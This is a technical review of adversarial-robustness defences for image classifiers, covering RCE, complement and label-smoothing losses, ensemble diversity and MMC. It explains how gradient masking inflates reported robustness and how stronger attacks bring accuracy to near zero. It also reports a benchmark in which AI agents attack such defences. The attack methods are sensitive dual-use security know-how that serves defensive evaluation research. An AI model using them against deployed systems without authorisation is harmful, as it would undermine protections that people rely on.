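Results for defences with mathematical guarantees fit this well. On CIFAR-10, the best provable classifier that Tramèr considered had a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a provable detector from another group reached 37% at 8/255.

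### Fourteen published claims

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave no robust accuracy, he estimated it by subtracting the false-positive, false-negative and ordinary error rates from 100%. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5% for attacks within an L2 distance of 4, so its estimated robust accuracy was 56%. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2, where the best known classifier had 10%.

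In 12 of the 14 cases, the implied classifier beat the state of the art. These are some of the comparisons:

| Detector | Dataset and limit | Detector's implied claim | Best classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞ 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
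| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

The paper describes the 12 detectors as implying robustness far beyond the state of the art. That is fair for most of them, but three, including the detector from Feinman and colleagues, exceed the state of the art by seven percentage points or less. The subtraction behind these figures counts some images twice, so the robustness actually claimed may be higher.

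Most of the 12 detectors were tested against a few fixed attacks, and their success was treated as if it covered every attack. A detector that looks too good on such tests has probably not been tested against a serious attacker.

### What the theorem implies for RCE

RCE isn't among the 14, and its published results aren't in the right form. Pang and colleagues report AUCs for the oblivious and black-box attacks, but an AUC doesn't determine a single pair of error rates. For the white-box attack, they report an average distortion.

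An average distortion can't be used in the theorem either, because the theorem needs the share of images that withstand every change up to some fixed size. An average of 3.89 could mean that every image needs a change of 3.89, or that half need only 0.5 and the rest 7.28, in which case an invisible change is enough for half the images. Each distortion is also only the smallest change that one search found, so a smaller one may exist.

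To at least check whether the white-box result is implausible, we can read it as generously as possible and assume that every CIFAR-10 image the detector accepts withstands any change up to the average L2 distance, 0.85. The median threshold rejects about half of all normal images, and those count as errors, so the theorem would give a classifier with about 50% robust accuracy at a distance of 0.42.

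That would not be a breakthrough today. The 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers that Bunzel (2026) lists in *VanillaBench* have an average robust accuracy of 76% at an L2 distance of 0.5. On MNIST, the same reading gives a robust accuracy of about 50% at a distance of 1.7, while the classifier in Tramèr's comparison has 72% at the larger distance of 2.1.

So the objection that undermines most of the 14 detectors doesn't apply to RCE's white-box figures. This is mainly because the threshold is so strict, which doesn't reflect well on RCE. A version that someone might deploy could reject 5% of normal images and misclassify 7%. If every remaining image withstood changes up to 0.85, that would imply a robust accuracy of 88% at 0.42. This would be a strong claim, but the RCE paper contains no such figure.

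### Adaptive tests since then

Some detector papers have adopted the stronger attacks. *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (2022) tests its detector with the orthogonal method and reports the robust accuracy of classifier and detector together, the kind of figure Tramèr's comparison requires.

Others still build adaptive tests on a weighted sum. *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) gives the detector's loss a weight σ between 0 and 1 and the classifier's loss the rest:

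| σ | Images that fool the classifier | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.3% | 98.1% |
| 0.4 | 61.2% | 98.7% |
| 0.8 | 48.0% | 98.2% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 93.0% |

The authors conclude that the detector withstands white-box attacks, but the last row suggests that the attack was broken. At σ = 1, the search ignores the label and only tries to make the image look normal to the detector. It starts at or near a normal image, which the detector would usually accept, so the starting image should pass unchanged. Yet the detector still detects most of the results as adversarial, unless the 93% covers only the few images whose label also changed. Either the gradient of the detector's loss is misleading or something else in the search has failed. Raising σ from 0 to 0.4 also failed to make the images harder to detect.

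A second test in the same paper alternates between the two losses, somewhat as the selective method does, but on a fixed schedule. Detection accuracy fell to 50.7% at first, then recovered to between 91% and 96% over the following epochs, presumably as the detector was trained further on such images. An attacker could then run the search again on the retrained detector.

*A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) still uses oblivious tests for adversarial images. The attacks are FGSM, BIM, C&W and DeepFool, all of which target only the classifier. Even without an adaptive attacker, the new detector does worse than an older baseline on CIFAR-100 under C&W and DeepFool.

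*AutoAdvExBench* tests whether AI agents can break defences against adversarial examples. It contains 51 working implementations of defences from 46 papers, filtered from 612,495 preprints, and 24 simplified defences from a self-study course. An agent gets a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images without exceeding a set limit on the size of the change, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The attack counts as successful if the defence's accuracy falls below half its original value.

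In the March 2025 version, the best agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 real implementations. In the version published at a conference that summer, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% and that all their agents together broke 37%, compared with 87% of the simplified defences. These models are no longer recent, so current agents would probably do better.

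Several detectors were among the defences that failed. Accuracy fell from 94% to 0% for BAARD, which runs three successive checks on each image, and from 71% to 0.1% for MagNet, which combines a detector with a network that cleans up the image.

An agent's failure to break a defence proves much less. None of the agents lowered the accuracy of the honeypot defence, although Bryniarski and colleagues had broken it completely four years earlier. The agents also failed on all 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, mostly because they called functions that don't exist in that version. They would have had the same problem with RCE's original code. Carlini and colleagues add that the agent never found the right fix when a defence had misleading gradients, which an attacker on RCE might have to repair.

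### The best robust accuracy today

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. It also records any lower accuracy that a better attack has produced. In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model at the usual L∞ limit of 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 73.7%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks that model first. Bunzel gives the record as 75.3%, but that is the score of a model called MeanSparse under AutoAttack alone. An attack adapted to MeanSparse lowers its accuracy to 73.1%.

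| Model | Accuracy on normal images | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| MeanSparse | 93.6% | 73.1% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |

Part of RCE's appeal in 2018 was that it didn't reduce accuracy on normal images, while adversarial training reduced it considerably. Adversarial training still lowers accuracy on average. Bunzel compares 96 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and finds the robust models 7.6 percentage points less accurate. The best robust model now classifies more normal images correctly than either of the RCE networks, which reached 93.0% and 93.4%, but this required a far larger network and 300 million synthetic training images.

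Two defences at the bottom of the leaderboard try, like RCE, to shape where images lie in hidden space. One restricts the hidden space and has a robust accuracy of 0.28%, and the other trains for tight clusters and has 0.00%. Neither uses K-density to reject images between the clusters, so these results don't apply directly to RCE, but they show that the classifier itself can have no robustness even when its hidden space is orderly.

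The theorem gives a standard of comparison for future tests of RCE at 8/255. A detector at that distance corresponds to a classifier at 4/255, where Tramèr put the state of the art at about 79% for training without extra data. If an RCE system reportedly handled 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at 8/255, counting rejected normal images as errors, readers would first need to check whether the attack was strong enough.

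## Other losses that even out the wrong-class probabilities

Pang and colleagues train networks to give the wrong classes equal probabilities mainly to help a detector. Other researchers have trained networks to do the same and claimed that the classifier alone then resists attack. Their results are relevant to RCE because some of these networks have been tested against much stronger attacks than RCE has. Pang and colleagues also report higher accuracy under simple attacks with the detector switched off, which may have the same explanation as the other networks' results.

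### Complement objective training

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class, so the network can divide the rest among the wrong classes in any way. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Complement Objective Training*, add a second objective for the rest, the complement entropy:

C = −Σ_{i≠y} F̂_i log F̂_i, where F̂_i = F_i / (1 − F_y)

y is the true class. The formula is the same as for non-ME, except that it leaves out the true class instead of the predicted one. Each training step updates the network twice, first to lower the cross-entropy and then to raise C, and training takes about 1.6 times as long. The first update is essential because C, like non-ME, does not depend on how confident the network is.

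Accuracy on normal images improved slightly. A ResNet-110's error on CIFAR-10 fell from 7.6% to an average of 7.0% over five runs, and a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet fell from 24.7% to 24.4%. The ImageNet result shows that a loss of this kind can work with a thousand classes, a number Pang and colleagues never tried with RCE.

To test robustness, Chen and colleagues attacked five CIFAR-10 networks with FGSM, allowing changes of up to 0.1 per pixel value, about three times the usual limit. They also transferred FGSM images from the ordinary networks to the new ones. Converted from error rates, the accuracies are:

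| Network | Ordinary training, white-box | Complement training, white-box | Complement training, transferred images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 37.8% | 47.3% | 45.0% |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 34.4% | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| ResNeXt-29 | 29.8% | 38.5% | 34.2% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 40.6% | 44.5% | 42.7% |
| DenseNet-BC-121 | 34.0% | 44.0% | 37.6% |

In every row, the new networks do better, but transferred images fool them more often than the white-box attack does, which Athalye and colleagues list as a warning sign of gradient masking. The design of the attack is a likely reason. Against the new networks, FGSM followed the sum of the cross-entropy gradient and the complement gradient, and the authors suspect that the complement gradient misdirects the attack. An attacker could leave it out, but the paper doesn't test a white-box attack that does so.

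The paper also has no white-box test with an iterative attack. Ten-step BIM images made using the ordinary ResNet-110 cut that network's accuracy to 12.0% and its counterpart's to 15.6%, so the counterpart's advantage shrinks from about ten percentage points to less than four.

### Guided complement entropy

Several of the same researchers then merged the two objectives into a single loss. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy*, minimise

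GCE = −F_y^a · C / log(L−1)

The factor F_y^a is small when the network is unsure of the true class and grows with its confidence, so training puts increasing weight on evening out the wrong-class probabilities. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the true class has all the probability and the wrong classes tie.

The three-class outputs from the discussion of non-ME show how heavily this loss favours equality. With a = 1/3, the value used in the attack experiments:

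| Output (true class first) | Cross-entropy | GCE |
|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.11 | −0.97 |
| (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) | 0.11 | −0.45 |
| (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) | 1.08 | −0.70 |

Cross-entropy gives the first two outputs the same loss. GCE gives a lower loss to a near-guess with equal wrong-class probabilities than to a confident, correct prediction with unequal ones. The exponent a therefore has to be chosen carefully. On CIFAR-10, a = 1/3 gave a 7.2% error on normal images, against 8.0% for cross-entropy, but a = 1/2 raised it to 9.2%.

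Chen and colleagues present the method as "adversarial defense for free", since it needs neither adversarial images nor a second network. These are their accuracies for a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ limit of 0.04 for the first four attacks:

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Complement objective | GCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 14.8% | 33.6% | 41.2% |
| BIM, 10 steps | 0.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| BIM with momentum, 40 steps | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.4% |
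| PGD, 40 steps | 0.0% | not given | 5.9% |
| C&W, no limit | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

Almost all of the gain under FGSM disappears under PGD. The 5.9% is an upper bound, and other figures in the same paper suggest that the searches were getting stuck. Raising the limit from 0.04 to 0.2 only lowered accuracy under BIM with momentum from 15.4% to 12.7%. On MNIST with a limit of 0.3, the GCE network kept 33.5% accuracy under BIM but only 2.2% under PGD, so a test with BIM alone would have overstated its robustness by at least 31 percentage points. C&W failed on 25.6% of the MNIST images even though it had no limit on the size of the change, which is another sign of gradient masking.

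Nobody seems to have published an independent re-test of GCE. The paper's own results show that GCE gives little protection on CIFAR-10, but not whether its true accuracy at 0.04 is a few per cent or zero.

### Label smoothing as a defence

Label smoothing also evens out the wrong classes, and its original purpose had nothing to do with attacks. Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, propose it as a cheap alternative to adversarial training. Their targets give the true class 1 − ε and distribute the remaining ε over the wrong classes according to some weights q_i. Training on such targets is the same as minimising

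CE + ε · (Z_y − Σ_{i≠y} q_i Z_i)

The added term penalises a large gap between the true class's logit and a weighted average of the others. The paper compares four ways of choosing the weights:

- Standard smoothing gives every wrong class the same weight.
- Adversarial smoothing gives all the weight to the wrong class with the lowest logit.
- Boltzmann smoothing spreads the weight but favours classes with low logits.
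- Second-best smoothing gives all the weight to the strongest rival.

Adversarial and Boltzmann smoothing raise the probabilities of whichever wrong classes are least likely, so they too should even out the wrong-class probabilities during training. Second-best smoothing instead concentrates the leftover probability in one wrong class.

In the most striking result, a small MNIST network under BIM with an L∞ limit of 0.4 had 0% accuracy when trained with ordinary labels and 81.5% when trained with standard label smoothing at ε = 0.005, which lowers the target for the true class only from 100% to 99.5%. An adversarially trained network reached 49.8%. With more smoothing, accuracy fell to 68.9% at ε = 0.1 and 16.5% at ε = 0.4.

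Second-best smoothing did nearly as well at ε = 0.005, with 80.8%, so equal wrong-class probabilities can't be what stopped BIM at that setting. *DeepTrust* (2025) also suggests that softened labels can help without evening out these probabilities, because it deals with Android malware detection, which has only one wrong class. It softens the labels with a second classifier's predictions, and weights of 0.1 or 0.2 make the detector more robust, while high weights make it less robust.

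On CIFAR-10, standard smoothing at ε = 0.4 raised a ResNet's accuracy under C&W from 1.5% to 15.9%. But according to a footnote, the attack ran for too few iterations on this network, and more iterations "would have broken the models".

### Why equal wrong classes can mislead an attack

The following derivation applies to any classifier that gives its wrong classes equal probability, which is what RCE training aims for. Nobody has measured the derived effect on an RCE network.

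FGSM, BIM and PGD normally follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it in terms of the logits:

∇CE = −(1 − F_y) ∇Z_y + Σ_{i≠y} F_i ∇Z_i

The wrong-class probabilities add up to 1 − F_y, so that factor can come out of the whole expression:

∇CE = (1 − F_y) · ( Σ_{i≠y} F̂_i ∇Z_i − ∇Z_y )

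The bracket gives the direction of the attack and the factor in front gives its strength.

In an ordinary network, one wrong class often holds most of the leftover probability, so the attack moves mainly towards that class. If all the wrong classes tie, each has a weight of 1/(L−1), and the attack moves in the direction that raises their average logit. But an attacker needs only one wrong class to overtake the true one, and this direction may lead away from that class.

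A made-up example with ten classes and a single pixel value p shows the problem. The attacker starts at p = 0 and may change p to any value between −1 and 1. The logit of the true class is always 2. One wrong class, B, has the logit 3p, and each of the other eight has the logit −p, so all nine tie at the start. An adversarial example exists because at p = 1 class B has a logit of 3, which is higher than the true class's 2.

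At p = 0, raising p lifts one logit at a rate of 3 and lowers eight at a rate of 1, so the average falls. The cross-entropy gradient therefore sends the attacker to p = −1, where the eight logits reach 1 and the label stays correct. A random starting point can help, because away from zero the wrong classes no longer tie:

| What the attack follows | Random starts that succeed |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy of the true class | 38% |
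| Largest wrong logit minus the true logit (margin loss) | 50% |
| Logit of B minus the true logit | 100% |

The margin loss helps only if B is the highest-scoring wrong class at the starting point. Targeting B always works, and an attacker who doesn't know which class to target can try all nine wrong classes in turn.

The strength of the gradient causes trouble in a different situation, when the network is extremely confident. With ten classes, tied wrong classes and a margin of 20, 1 − F_y is about 2 × 10⁻⁸. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so even a value this small would be enough, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. The gap between 1 and the next smaller 32-bit number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so F_y becomes exactly 1 and the term for the true class's logit vanishes. The wrong-class probabilities, about 2 × 10⁻⁹ each, can still be stored as nonzero numbers, and the remaining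 gradient then raises their average logit but doesn't lower the true one.

An attacker has several ways to restore the signal:

- The margin loss has the gradient ∇Z_k − ∇Z_y, where k is the strongest rival. No probability multiplies it, so it doesn't shrink.
- An attack that raises the probability of a chosen class t follows approximately ∇Z_t − ∇Z_y. At a margin of 20, its coefficients are close to 1, about 50 million times as large as before.
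- Dividing all the logits by 10 reduces the margin from 20 to 2 and raises 1 − F_y to about 0.55, without changing any label.

Croce and Hein tested a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient was zero at almost every pixel value. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD much more effective against it.

For RCE, this means the FGSM and BIM results are the ones to distrust. ILCM aims at a chosen class and C&W uses the margin loss, so vanishing cross-entropy gradients can't explain RCE's gains under those attacks. It also isn't clear that rounding affects RCE more than ordinary training. If the true class leads by m and nine wrong classes tie, the gradient that widens the lead is about 9e^(−m) in cross-entropy training and about e^(−m)/9 in RCE training, which is 81 times smaller. If training stops once the gradient falls to the same size, the RCE network's lead will be smaller by log 81,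 or about 4.4. This might also partly explain why C&W-hc, which requires a lead of 10, needed so much more distortion on RCE networks.

Even AutoAttack, the standard test today, needs some care with models trained this way. One of its losses divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. If the wrong classes tie exactly, the margin equals this gap, so the loss is −1 whatever the margin. Its gradient then separates the second class from the third without lowering the true class's logit. This should matter only until the tie breaks, and AutoAttack also includes attacks that don't use this loss, but an evaluator of RCE should check for the problem.

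### Near-zero loss in ordinary networks

Vanishing gradients are not confined to unusual defences. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, studied networks with no defence at all and found that many of the images on which FGSM failed had a loss below 10⁻⁸. Their correction is to repeat the failed attacks with the second most likely class as the target. With an L∞ limit of 4/255, half the usual one, it changed the accuracies on CIFAR-10 as follows:

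| Network | FGSM | FGSM, corrected | PGD | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 19.5% | 10.8% | 2.55% | 1.68% |
| Small network with batch normalisation | 28.7% | 9.9% | 6.26% | 0.10% |
| WideResNet-28 | 21.9% | 11.3% | 0.02% | 0.00% |

All three networks used ordinary cross-entropy training. The uncorrected PGD attack had as many random starts as the corrected one had total attempts, so the corrected attack's extra success doesn't come from trying more often. Plain FGSM has no random starts, so its corrected version got an extra attempt.

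In another experiment, a network 16 times as wide as a small one seemed about 10 percentage points more robust under PGD. After Lee and Chandrakasan corrected for near-zero loss and for a smaller problem with non-smooth functions in the network, the difference fell to 0.4 points. A ten-point difference between training methods under FGSM or a short BIM run, such as those in the RCE paper's plots, could therefore come entirely from how well the attack works on each network.

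### Stronger attacks on smoothed networks

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, put label smoothing through a much wider range of attacks. They trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with a smoothing factor of 0.9, which gives the true class a target of 19% and each wrong class 9%. They chose that value because it produced the highest accuracy under PGD. For comparison, they attacked a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues. The limit was 8/255 for both:

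| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 86.8% |
| FGSM | 67.2% | 56.9% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps, margin loss | 74.1% | 50.7% |
| PGD images from an ordinary network | 8.2% | 85.2% |
| PGD with a new target class at each restart | 25.0% | 50.3% |
| PGD with automatic step sizes | 6.9% | 49.4% |
| PGD from diversified starting points | 0.15% | 49.1% |

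Label smoothing gives practically no robustness, although it beats adversarial training in each of the first four rows. The last row shows this with an attack that restarts 20 times and chooses its starting points by first pushing the network's logits in random directions. The adversarially trained network is about equally robust to every white-box attack except FGSM, which is weak.

In the first rows, FGSM fooled the smoothed network more often than 20 steps of PGD did, although FGSM takes only one step and should be weaker. Fu and colleagues also found that larger steps worked better than smaller ones. The original C&W attack, with an L2 limit of 0.55, reduced accuracy to 37.8% when it started from the image itself and to 8.5% when it started from a black image. These results are consistent with a search that gets stuck close to the original image.

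The table can also be used to check the derivation. With targets of 19% and 9%, the expected margin is log(0.19/0.09), or 0.75, which agrees with the range of logits measured on the network. At such a small margin, 1 − F_y is about 0.81, so the gradient can't have vanished, and the problem must be its direction. Changing the target class helped a great deal, as the derivation predicts, but switching to the margin loss alone made almost no difference, and the starting point mattered more than either. Tied wrong classes are therefore at most part of the explanation, and the authors say they haven't found the underlying cause.

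Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, offer a more specific explanation. The gradient of the margin loss is the sum of a part that raises the strongest wrong logit and a part that lowers the true one. Smoothing flattens the wrong logits around normal images, so the first part becomes small and the second dominates, even where following it does not lead to a misclassification. On some images, an attack succeeds only if it first raises the true class's logit. Their attack follows only one of the two parts for its first 20 steps, switching parts at each restart, and then follows the full margin loss for 80 steps.

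They trained a WideResNet with a smoothing factor of 0.5 and no adversarial training. It kept an accuracy of 10.9% under PGD and 0.0% under the new attack. They also tested three published defences that combine label smoothing with some form of adversarial training:

| Defence | PGD | New attack | Ensemble of four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.1% | 45.1% | 36.6% |
| Feature scattering | 69.4% | 42.2% | 36.3% |
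| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.2% | 39.4% | 36.5% |
| Mądry and colleagues, no smoothing | 45.3% | 44.7% | 44.5% |

The three smoothed defences lead the unsmoothed one by 16 to 28 percentage points under PGD but trail it by about 8 points under the ensemble.

Fu and colleagues nevertheless recommend label smoothing for anyone who needs a modest defence quickly, because it adds almost no computation and keeps accuracy on normal images high. Their own transfer test undermines this advice. An attacker who has never seen the smoothed network can train an ordinary one, run plain PGD on it and use the resulting images to reduce the smoothed network's accuracy to 8.2%.

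The RCE network and this label-smoothed network both give the wrong classes nearly equal probabilities, but RCE gives the true class nearly all the probability, while a smoothing factor of 0.9 leaves it with about 19%. RCE also did better in its own transfer test, although that test used only low-confidence images. The failure of label smoothing is a reason to run the same attacks on an RCE classifier, but we can't infer the results from it.

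### Smoothing combined with adversarial training

Smoothing has a better case as an addition to adversarial training. Much depends on how strong the training attack is.

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, first combined smoothing with a weak form of adversarial training, which adds random noise to each image and then takes a single FGSM step. Without smoothing, the resulting CIFAR-10 network had no robustness, and its accuracy under PGD was 0%. As they increased the smoothing, that accuracy rose to about 75%.

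To test whether the robustness was real, they used a second network without gradient masking to guide the attack. A WideResNet trained in the same way kept 72.9% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD but only 29.7% under 50 steps of the guided attack. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 39.5% and 1.6%.

The masking mostly disappears with a multi-step training attack. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is because the attack has already pushed the training images towards particular wrong classes, which prevents the wrong logits from becoming uniform. PGD still overestimated robustness somewhat in their own test. Smoothing raised the accuracy of a network trained by Mądry's method from 45.3% to 51.2% under PGD, but under their stronger attack accuracy fell from 44.7% to 44.5%. Replacing cross-entropy with GCE in adversarial training also had little effect. Chen and colleagues report a rise from 41.50%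 to 41.57% under PGD on CIFAR-10, or seven images out of 10,000.

Naseer and colleagues warn that heavy smoothing can even reduce robustness, and cite a drop on CIFAR-10 for TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. Their tables allow six such comparisons under the guided attack, with a target of 50% for the true class in the smoothed versions:

| Dataset | Mądry's method | Mądry's method, smoothed | TRADES | TRADES, smoothed |
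|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 44.0% | 44.7% | 52.8% | 51.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.0% | 23.4% | 25.1% | 25.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 46.0% | 46.3% | 55.0% | 55.9% |

The smoothed network does worse only in the comparison they cite. It does slightly better in the other five, but no difference exceeds one percentage point, so these differences could be ordinary variation between training runs. They also cite later work from Pang's group, which found that moderate smoothing helps adversarial training but too much hurts it.

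More recent papers treat the benefit as established when the labels are well chosen. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) credits smoothed labels with raising peak robustness and reducing robust overfitting, a decline in robustness on new images late in training, but says nobody has a unified explanation. Its examples are mostly labels produced by another network or by averaging a network's earlier predictions. Such labels can give a truck more probability than a frog when the image shows a car, so they preserve differences between the wrong classes that RCE training removes.

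The best amount of smoothing is also unsettled. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) compares a smoothing coefficient of 0.2 for every class with a scheme that uses 0.05 for hard classes and 0.35 for easy ones. The second scheme made the worst class considerably more robust and left average robustness about the same. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds plain label smoothing inadequate for hard examples and smooths each example in proportion to its difficulty. The two recommendations seem opposed, although one concerns whole classes and the other individual images.

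## Attacks on the same group's later defences

Pang's group used the ideas behind RCE in two later defences. One trains several networks to give different predictions for the wrong classes, and the other fixes the position of each class in hidden space. Unlike RCE, both have since been attacked by outside researchers.

### An ensemble that disagrees about the wrong classes

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks. Averaging alone gives little protection, because an image that fools one network often fools the others too. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) train the networks together so that they agree on the right class but differ on the rest. If one network's second choice for a picture of a bus is "cat" and another's is "ship", a change that pushes the first towards "cat" should have less effect on the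 second.

To measure the disagreement, they take each network's probabilities without the true class, scale that list to length 1, and use the lists as the columns of a matrix M:

diversity = det(MᵀM)

For two networks, the diversity equals 1 minus the squared cosine of the angle between their lists of wrong-class probabilities. With two wrong classes, the diversity is only 0.08 if one network splits its wrong-class probability between them 4:3 and the other splits it 3:4. It reaches its maximum of 1 if each network puts all of that probability on a different wrong class.

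Training then minimises

Σ CE_k − α · H − β · log(diversity)

where CE_k is the cross-entropy loss of network k and H is the entropy of the averaged probabilities. The diversity term cannot work alone. Without H, the best solution gives the true class 100% in every network, which leaves nothing for the networks to disagree about. With H, the average behaves as if trained with label smoothing.

For three networks, ten classes and α = 2, the paper's formula gives the true class an ideal probability of about 59%. Each network divides the other 41% equally among a different three of the nine wrong classes, at roughly 14% each, so every wrong class averages about 4.6% across the ensemble. The training therefore favours equal wrong-class probabilities in the ensemble's average, as RCE does, but unequal ones in each network.

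Pang and colleagues report these accuracies for three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, with L∞ limits on the 0–1 scale:

| Attack | Ordinary ensemble | Entropy term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, limit 0.02 | 36.5% | 57.4% | 61.7% |
| BIM, limit 0.01 | 18.5% | 44.0% | 46.6% |
| PGD, limit 0.01 | 23.4% | 43.2% | 48.4% |
| PGD, limit 0.02 | 6.6% | 26.8% | 30.4% |

The error on normal images fell slightly, from 6.78% to 6.56%, and training took about 10% longer. Under PGD at 0.01, the entropy term alone provided 20 of the 25 percentage points gained. The authors point out that this term also makes the members more diverse. But its main effect is a kind of label smoothing, which had made PGD unreliable on other networks.

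### From 48% to 0%

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined 13 defences from three leading conferences. Nearly all the defences came with adaptive tests. They saw nothing in the ensemble's loss that should mask gradients, so they expected ordinary attacks to succeed if run for long enough.

The published results suggested that the attacks had stopped too early, partly because the ensemble seemed more robust than an adversarially trained one at a limit of 0.02, with 30.4% against 27.8%. That comparison is flawed, because the first figure comes from PGD and the second from BIM. The adversarially trained ensemble does better when both are attacked with PGD (32.8% against 30.4%) and worse when both are attacked with BIM (27.8% against 31.0%).

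BIM also often did more damage than PGD on CIFAR-10, which is odd because the two differ only in where they start. The step size may explain this. Both attacks took ten steps of ε/10, so they could move a pixel value by at most ε. BIM starts in the middle of the permitted range and can just reach either edge. PGD starts at a random point, from which the far edge can be almost 2ε away. If the attack needs to push every pixel value to a particular edge, about half of them start too far away for PGD to get them there.

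Tramèr and colleagues attacked the authors' own trained ensemble at a limit of 0.01, about a third of the usual one, and strengthened the attack in stages:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| Brendel and Bethge's attack added | 5% |
| The same attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

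Unlike PGD, Brendel and Bethge's attack starts at a heavily altered image that the network already gets wrong, then follows the decision boundary back towards the original. Only the last few images required it. Nearly half of the total drop came from changing the step size.

### Fixed centres for the classes

RCE asks for equal wrong-class probabilities but lets the hidden vectors of one class spread out in many directions. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, remove most of that freedom with the Max-Mahalanobis centre (MMC) loss:

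MMC = ½ ‖h − μ_y‖²

Here h is the hidden vector and μ_y is the centre assigned to the true class. The centres all have the same length and lie as far apart in angle as possible. For example, three centres form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. The centres stay fixed throughout training, and the network predicts the class whose centre is nearest to h.

The MMC loss is meant to pack training images densely in hidden space, so that the network has enough examples in each neighbourhood to learn robustly. A softmax loss depends only on the gaps between logits, so it can keep falling as hidden vectors move outwards and spread apart. The MMC loss falls only as they approach the centre for their class. The theorems for MMC describe this density but, like those for RCE, do not limit how far a small change in the pixels can move a hidden vector.

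In the main experiments, the centres have length 10, which places any two of the ten classes' centres 14.9 apart. An image exactly at its own centre is equally far from the other nine, so the wrong classes all get equal probability. The MMC loss therefore encourages equal wrong-class probabilities, as RCE does, and also encourages tight clusters.

On CIFAR-10 at the usual limit of 8/255, Pang and colleagues report:

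| Training | Normal images | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9% | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| MMC, random centres | 92.3% | 29.2% | 18.4% |
| MMC | 92.7% | 36.0% | 24.8% |
| Adversarial training with cross-entropy | 80.9% | 55.4% | 53.9% |

The group tried to rule out gradient masking. They adapted the attack's loss to MMC, tested adversarial images made against other networks, and ran SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs on many slightly altered copies of an image. As they raised the number of copies from 128 to 8,192, accuracy fell from 57% to 37%, still higher than under PGD. They took this as evidence that the robustness was real.

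In their CIFAR-100 results, however, targeted PGD, which aims at a chosen wrong class, reduced accuracy to 15.1%, while untargeted PGD, which accepts any wrong class, reduced it only to 21.9%. Any image that fools the network in the targeted test would also count as a success in the untargeted one, so the untargeted attack was missing adversarial examples.

### Aiming at the centres

When a defence changes the training loss, Tramèr and colleagues first suspect that cross-entropy is a poor objective for the attack. They inspected the MMC network's logits and found the largest near 0 and the others near −200. These values make sense if each logit is minus the squared distance to a class centre, because the centres are about 14.9 apart and 14.9² is about 222. A wrong class then has a probability of about e^−222, which is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number to represent, and the gradient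 of the cross-entropy vanishes.

Dividing the logits by a large constant helped a little and brought accuracy down from 24% to 18%. The researchers then dropped cross-entropy and minimised the squared distance to a wrong class's centre:

‖h(x′) − μ_i‖²

They tried every wrong class in turn. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at the usual limit of 8/255.

The direction of the gradient may explain why rescaling was not enough. When all nine wrong classes tie, cross-entropy pushes the hidden vector from its class centre straight towards the origin, where all ten classes tie. The origin is 10 away, while the boundary with any single wrong class is 7.5 away. The attack therefore starts in a direction that takes it about a third farther than necessary. This follows from the positions of the centres, and Tramèr and colleagues did not test it.

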